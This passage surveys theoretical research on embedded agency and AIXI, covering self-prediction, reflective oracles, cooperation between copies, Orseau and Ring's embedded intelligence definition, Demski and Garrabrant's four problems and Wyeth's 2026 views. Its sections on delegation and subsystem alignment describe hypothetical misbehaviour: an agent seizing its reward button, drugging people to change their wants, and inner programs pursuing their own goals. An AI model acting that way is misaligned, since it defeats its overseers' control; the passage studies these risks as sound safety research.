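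Such an agent may also trust itself too little. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent wants to swim to a better island. Suppose arriving is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning 0. If the agent thinks it is less than 50% likely to swim once it is in the water, it stays put and never learns that it would have swum.

Wyeth tried to prove that enough self-trust solves this problem, because an agent that is nearly certain it will keep choosing in the same way should act almost optimally. He has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof does not account for the agent undervaluing actions it does not take, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated. Meulemans and colleagues proved that for any fixed number of planning steps, including Self-AIXI's single step, some reference machine and some computable environment prevent the agent from ever reaching its best policy. They also have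 a positive result for agents that plan further ahead over time.

### Universes that include the agent

Meulemans and colleagues replaced environments with universes. A universe is a single program that generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts, and the agent uses both to update its beliefs about universes. They proved that when such agents have access to the same reflective oracle, a universe containing them belongs to their hypothesis class, so each has a grain of truth. Their predictions of themselves and of each other then converge to the truth. They also constructed an alternative to the oracle, a predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can consult.

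An agent with beliefs about whole universes can connect its own behaviour with that of others, which can change how it plays a prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defection is the standard game-theoretic choice because it yields 1 more whatever the other player does. But an exact copy of the agent always makes the same move as the agent, so against a copy, cooperation yields 2 and defection yields 1. An agent that gives probability $p$ to facing a copy expects to gain $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ by cooperating instead of defecting, so it cooperates when $p$ is above 1/2.

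Meulemans and colleagues show how two copies could come to this conclusion without being told that they are copies. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each agent cares only about the current round and starts with a 10% belief that the other is a copy, or odds of 1 to 9. Both defect at first. A copy is certain to make the same move, but suppose an unrelated opponent has only a 1/2 chance of doing so in each of the first four rounds. Each matching move then doubles the odds, to 2, 4, 8 and finally 16 to 9. From the fifth round on, each agent thinks the other is probably a copy, and both cooperate.

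The outcome depends on the prior. Some unrelated opponents would also defect forever, so mutual defection provides only limited evidence that the opponent is a copy, and agents that start with too little belief in copies never cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior favours copies, since describing two identical agents takes about half as many bits as describing two different ones of similar complexity. They proved that such a prior links the agent to its environment to some degree on any reference machine, though the strength of the link in a particular case depends on the machine.

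The result also relies on evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. Causal decision theory counts only the action's effects, and cooperating does not cause the copy to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal reasoning suits an agent that intervenes from outside, whereas an embedded agent's decision is an event in the universe it is trying to predict. They acknowledge that, under their approach, an agent can come to believe that departing from its habits would be evidence of living in a bad universe, and that this belief stops it from ever testing whether departing would be bad.

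### Limits on computation and self-improvement

Reflective oracles let an agent reason about agents as powerful as itself by giving the agent and its world the same unlimited computing power. A physical agent is smaller than its world and cannot compute everything that happens there, which was the point of Soares's argument about time limits. He concluded that such an agent needs a theory of logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the results of calculations. Wyeth thinks such a theory will be hard to find. He says the best current proposals outperform every polynomial-time method but take exponential time themselves.

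Wyeth no longer expects AIXI theory to deal with limited computation directly. An agent with AIXI's resources has no use for a calculator or a notepad, so the theory cannot explain when a real agent should use one. He also thinks the MIRI critics set a very high bar, because a full theory of embedded agency would come close to being a design for superintelligence. That is a fair point about the difficulty of the problem, but the existing theory is still incomplete.

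Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical approximation of their agents will lack a grain of truth, and they do not know how quickly the benefits would fade. Their agents also depend on sharing one oracle whose answers are consistent with each other from the start, but real agents that meet for the first time have nothing like it.

Self-improvement is also missing. Wyeth and Hutter call unlimited computing power the main limitation of reflective AIXI, and a serious one. Faster hardware or more efficient code would gain such an agent nothing, so it is unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement, in which each version of a system builds a better one. Meulemans and colleagues also leave open how an embedded agent could rewrite its own decision procedure and be sure that the new version kept its goals.

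## Defining an agent that is part of its world

A theory of embedded agents has to cover cases in which thinking itself changes the outcome. One such case is Soares's Heating Up game, which involves a box of prizes and a thermometer. The agent gets 1 for taking a single prize, 10 for cracking the box open and 0 if it overheats. The hard part of cracking the box is reversing a hash, which means recovering an input from its scrambled output.

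A fixed channel for actions and percepts cannot express this rule. If one agent finds the hard action by brute force and overheats, while another has the answer built in and stays cool, both send the same action. An environment in Hutter's framework therefore has to treat them alike, but the game scores the first agent 0 and the second 10. Adding a temperature reading to the channel would not solve the problem, because someone would still have to specify how much heat each agent's computation produces on its hardware. Soares concluded that a theory must locate the agent inside the environment and then work out what it could have done there, but he had no general method for either step.

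### Moving the agent into the world

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had already proposed a definition of intelligence for agents that are part of the world, which computes and alters them. They reached it in three steps.

"Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" begins with a self-modifying agent that has limited time and memory. Its definition of the best such agent combines the Legg-Hutter measure with Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, which looks for the best program that a given machine can run. In each cycle, the agent's program receives the latest observation and outputs an action and the program for the next cycle. It can keep its code, improve it, or store the observation in it. If the program exceeds its limit on steps or bits, default values replace its output. The best agent is therefore good at rewriting itself as well as at acting, but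 the environment still receives only its actions.

The space-embedded agent keeps its code and memory in the environment. It proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it actually gets. An engineer might install a better one, or an anvil might leave it with no working program. Such an agent can in principle predict that humans will upgrade its code, which Orseau and Ring say neither AIXI nor AIXItl can do. Its code still runs on a separate machine with unlimited computing power.

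If the world can read an agent's code, no reward-learning agent can match every other agent in every environment, even in the long run. For any agent, there is an environment that checks for its code and gives it a reward of 0 forever, while giving all other agents 1. An agent can therefore do worse than another that behaves identically, which is impossible when a Cartesian boundary separates the agent from its environment. There can still be an agent that is best on average across environments.

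In the final step the environment also runs the agent's code. This space-time-embedded agent needs no separate time limit, because the environment determines how much computing it gets. Orseau and Ring define the best one as follows:

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t}) \left[ \gamma_t \, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t}) \right]$$

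- $\pi_1$ is the agent's initial program, and $\pi_t$ is whatever occupies the agent's part of the world at step $t$.
- $\pi_{<t}$ is the history of that part before step $t$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ is the history up to and including step $t$.
- $\Pi$ is the set of all programs, and $\Pi^{l}$ is the set of programs of at most $l$ bits.
- $\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})$ is the probability that the world produces $\pi_t$ after that history.
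- $u$ is the utility of a history, between 0 and 1.
- $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$; the weights of all steps add up to 1.
- $V$ is the expected weighted utility still to come, and $\pi^*$ is the best initial program.

The equations compare what the world would turn each initial program into, and contain no separate actions or percepts. The limit of $l$ bits applies only to the initial program, which may grow afterwards. Without a limit, the best initial program might be infinitely long. In practice, $l$ is the number of bits the programmers are prepared to write.

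Orseau and Ring's example uses the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells in which a rule updates each cell according to its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The agent starts as a small square of cells. Its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", stays intact, and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart.

As an invented example, suppose that only two later steps count, each with weight 1/2. One starting pattern keeps its heart intact with probability 1 at the first step and 0.4 at the second, so its value is 0.7. Another takes a risk early on to get out of the gliders' way, and its heart is intact with probability 0.8 at both steps. Its value is 0.8, so it is the better agent if it fits into $l$ bits. Over longer periods, a good agent may have to learn about its surroundings and react to them. It may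 also become harder to tell the agent from its surroundings, since the heart can drift away from its original cells.

The Heating Up game fits this definition too. If $\rho$ covers the processor, the box and the thermometer, a program that overheats has a low value.

### The designer outside the world

Orseau and Ring acknowledge that the agent's own choices are just computations that the world carries out, and that genuine choice belongs to whatever process sets the initial program, such as its programmers. Demski and Garrabrant object that the definition therefore relies on a kind of super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside and then places an agent in it, whereas an embedded agent cannot step outside the universe to work out how to think. Wyeth similarly objects in *Responses to All Criticisms of AIXI* that if the agent's policy is not the main thing being designed,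 the result may be better described as a tool for a particular task.

Soares instead objects that the definition needs $\rho$ before it can rank any programs. Since $\rho$ expresses the designers' beliefs about the world, the definition gives little guidance on how to form them, which is the question of naturalized induction. Orseau and Ring suggest a universal prior like Solomonoff's, biased with everything humans know, but admit that they have little insight into $\rho$. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the definition seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful as an account of intelligence.

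Orseau and Ring claim that their equation "precisely represents the goal" of people trying to build general AI in our world. It is a convincing statement of the designers' problem, because programmers write some initial code and physics determines what happens after that. But it doesn't explain how the code should reason. For example, if self-reference is a difficulty, the best program handles it to whatever extent is useful, but the equation doesn't show how.

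In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give the agent more structure. Their world can run any algorithm and follows the same local rule everywhere, as the Game of Life does. The agent is an automaton with input cells, output cells and internal cells. They proved that if the input cells are exactly the outside cells that can affect the internal ones over some fixed number of steps, the automaton interacts with the rest of the world as an ordinary agent does, receiving observations and sending actions.

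A boundary can thus follow from how the world is laid out rather than from an assumption. This boundary is weaker than AIXI's because inputs can change the automaton's internal state, and the theorem does not rule out changes that wreck the automaton.

Lewandowski and colleagues also proved that every such automaton has finite capacity, so there are sequences of inputs and outputs that it cannot realise. They point out that Orseau and Ring did not study learning under this limit. They propose rewarding "interactivity", meaning future behaviour that is complex but predictable from past behaviour. They proved that an agent maximising a practical version of this measure does worse if it ever stops learning. They only speculate that an agent good at maximising interactivity would have the capacity to learn other goals.

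### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency*, published as posts in 2018 and as a paper in 2019, explains the subject through two characters. One of them, Alexei, plays a video game that he observes only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. AIXI is a mathematical model of Alexei.

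Emmy, Demski and Garrabrant's example of an embedded agent, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no clear input and output channels, and she is smaller than her world and made of the same materials. She can therefore improve herself, but parts of her can also go wrong. They divide the task of understanding her into four overlapping problems: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment.

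### Decision theory and the five-and-ten problem

AIXI chooses by feeding each possible action into its programs and comparing the rewards. This assumes the world is a function of the action. But Emmy's action is a fact about the world, and she may be able to deduce it if she knows her own code. It is then unclear what she should mean by "what would happen if I did something else". Ordinary conditional probability is undefined here, because the probability of an outcome given an action she certainly won't take is 0/0.

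The five-and-ten problem shows how this can fail badly. An agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and its only goal is to get the most money. Its program searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get $x$, and if I take the 10, I get $y$". If it proves such a statement with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. The universe is a second program, which pays the agent the value of the note it takes, and each program can refer to the other's code.

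The agent should take the 10. But let S be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose that S has a proof. An agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the 5.
2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The second half is true as well, because the agent does not take the 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
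4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent can prove this much by following the same steps.
5. Löb's theorem states that whenever a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can prove S.
6. S therefore has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant consider several repairs. The agent could look for short proofs first and take whichever note they indicate is better. This works here, but in a universe that is harder to predict, the misleading proof may be the shortest one. Giving the agent a little uncertainty about its own actions does not reliably help either. Suppose an agent almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It may then avoid going right because it associates doing so with being damaged.

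Another repair is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random, so that it learns from experience. But an action taken at random can have different consequences from the same action taken habitually. For example, an interviewer who can read a security guard's code might overlook a rare, random theft but refuse to hire a guard who steals routinely.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that nobody has a formal theory that explains how humans take the $10 without difficulty. They do not expect advanced machines to leave it behind.

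### World-models that fit inside the agent

AIXI considers every computable world in full detail. Emmy cannot store even one complete model of her own world, so the true model is not among her hypotheses.

Some guarantees hold even if no program describes the world correctly. If a Bayesian predictor gives a program a prior weight of 1/8, its total prediction error, measured in bits, exceeds that program's by at most 3. Demski and Garrabrant therefore think it misleading to say that AIXI assumes a computable world, since even in an uncomputable world it would predict nearly as well as any computable predictor. But the known optimality results for AIXI's actions require a correct hypothesis to be among those it considers. Without one, a Bayesian agent may also misidentify causes or have beliefs that oscillate forever.

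Emmy also needs models at several levels of detail, including concepts like tables and chairs, and she needs to connect them with her goals. Soares gives the example of an agent that should make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four others. A program that simulates the world has no label on the part that represents a carbon atom. If the world turns out to run on quantum mechanics, the agent must also work out what "atom" refers to in the new theory. AIXI avoids this task because it receives its goal as a number.

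### Trusting successors and parts

Robust delegation is the problem of getting a more capable system to pursue one's own goals. Emmy faces it when she builds a helper or improves herself. When she improves herself, she has to trust a later self whose choices she can't fully predict. AIXI never has to do this, because its rule stays the same and it has unlimited power to work out the consequences.

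Formal attempts to make an agent trust its later selves fail in two ways. If the agent trusts them because it trusts its own proofs, it becomes inconsistent, for reasons connected with Löb's theorem. If it trusts them without a reason, it may put off a task forever, since it can always leave the task to a later self.

AIXI's programmers also have a delegation problem, because if they reward it by pressing a button, AIXI can get more reward by seizing the button than by doing what they want. Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that judges the expected outcomes of its plans by its current utility function, so that a plan to tamper with the function scores badly. This removes the incentive to seize the button, but someone still has to specify the function. If the function refers to whatever humans want, the agent might give people a drug that makes them want something easier to provide.

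Subsystem alignment concerns conflicts inside the agent. AIXI's definition specifies the best action in one mathematical step, without describing a process for finding it. A physical agent has to search for solutions, and the search may turn up a program that pursues a goal of its own. For example, evolution selected for reproduction but produced humans who want many other things.

Testing gives limited protection. Suppose a program should print only 1s, and a single 0 would be a disaster. To be certain that an arbitrary program is safe, a tester who cannot understand its code would have to watch it run for a time that grows faster than any computable function of the program's length.

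AIXI may not escape this problem entirely. Paul Christiano has argued that some short programs in a universal prior simulate whole civilisations, which might try to manipulate anyone who uses that prior for predictions. Wyeth at first rejected the argument in *Responses to All Criticisms of AIXI*, but later added a note there calling it plausible.

### Whether to build on AIXI

Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI "as a bit of a foil", but also as inspiration. AIXI makes them feel that they really understand how Alexei works, and they want to understand Emmy equally well. Wyeth argues that research on embedded agents should build on AIXI directly. He says that even AIXI's critics usually accept it as an excellent model for a restricted setting, so the precise ways it fails elsewhere should be informative. He first presented his essay as a set of rebuttals but later called that a drastic overstatement.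 He now thinks many of the criticisms are roughly correct but not formal enough.

Wyeth expects that "some embarrassingly small modification" of AIXI will overcome or at least patch the problems of embeddedness, and he cites Self-AIXI and reflective oracles as reasons for optimism. He also points out that standard training of large language models does not address embeddedness, although many people expect these models to lead to general AI.

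In the same essay, Wyeth calls the overheating example far-fetched, as well as a related case where an agent negotiates with someone who can read its code. He compares the second case to one where a doctor will treat a patient only if a brain scan shows a particular pattern. Most humans would fail that test too, because they can only steer their thoughts in a general way. Wyeth suggests giving AIXI approximations a similar ability by having an inner agent choose which computations an outer one runs.

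This would help with the Heating Up game, because the intensive computation would become an action that the environment could respond to. The model would still leave out the heat from the inner agent's own deliberation. Wyeth concedes that stopping at one level is a little inelegant, but he doubts that further levels of thinking about thinking would help much. He also concedes that AIXI is not a model of self-improvement.

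Wyeth's posts from 2026 question how much theory there is to find. In *"We are confused about agency"*, from February, he gives a probability of about 65% that "confused" is the wrong description. He compares agency to biological life, which has some general principles and many different mechanisms, and he does not expect a clean theory of agents with limited resources. One commenter replied that the present theory, in which agents maximise expected utility, has enough anomalies to suggest that there is a much better one to find, as there was in physics before Einstein. Wyeth answered that AI safety is an engineering problem, more like landing on the moon. Another commenter said the field is at the stage of the rocket equation. Neither side has a proof, and they disagree largely about what to expect from future research.

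In March, Wyeth's *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* placed AIXI about halfway between MIRI's way of thinking and that of machine learning researchers. Wyeth argued that objections about embedded agency may matter less in the fairly slow takeoff now under way, because pretrained networks are close to the black-box predictors of AIXI theory and self-improvement so far looks more like faster software engineering than like a program rewriting itself. He acknowledged that reinforcement learning does not produce the explicit planning found in AIXI. A commenter objected that AIXI does not capture inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system adopts the goal it was trained on. Wyeth replied with several ways such a system might stop pursuing reward. He said that his remaining confusions felt "somewhat embedded agency shaped", but he was not confident that this was the right frame.

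In July 2026, Wyeth and colleagues announced AIXI Labs, a safety organisation built around the theory. Wyeth provisionally holds that AIXI is the minimal model rich enough to capture the problem of aligning a superintelligence. The announcement still lists as an open question how best to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve. They also believe that increasingly powerful agents, trained continually over long horizons, converge towards some version of AIXI. A commenter saw little reason to expect this of real systems, because developers use reward as a signal to shape behaviour, whereas AIXI treats reward as the goal itself.
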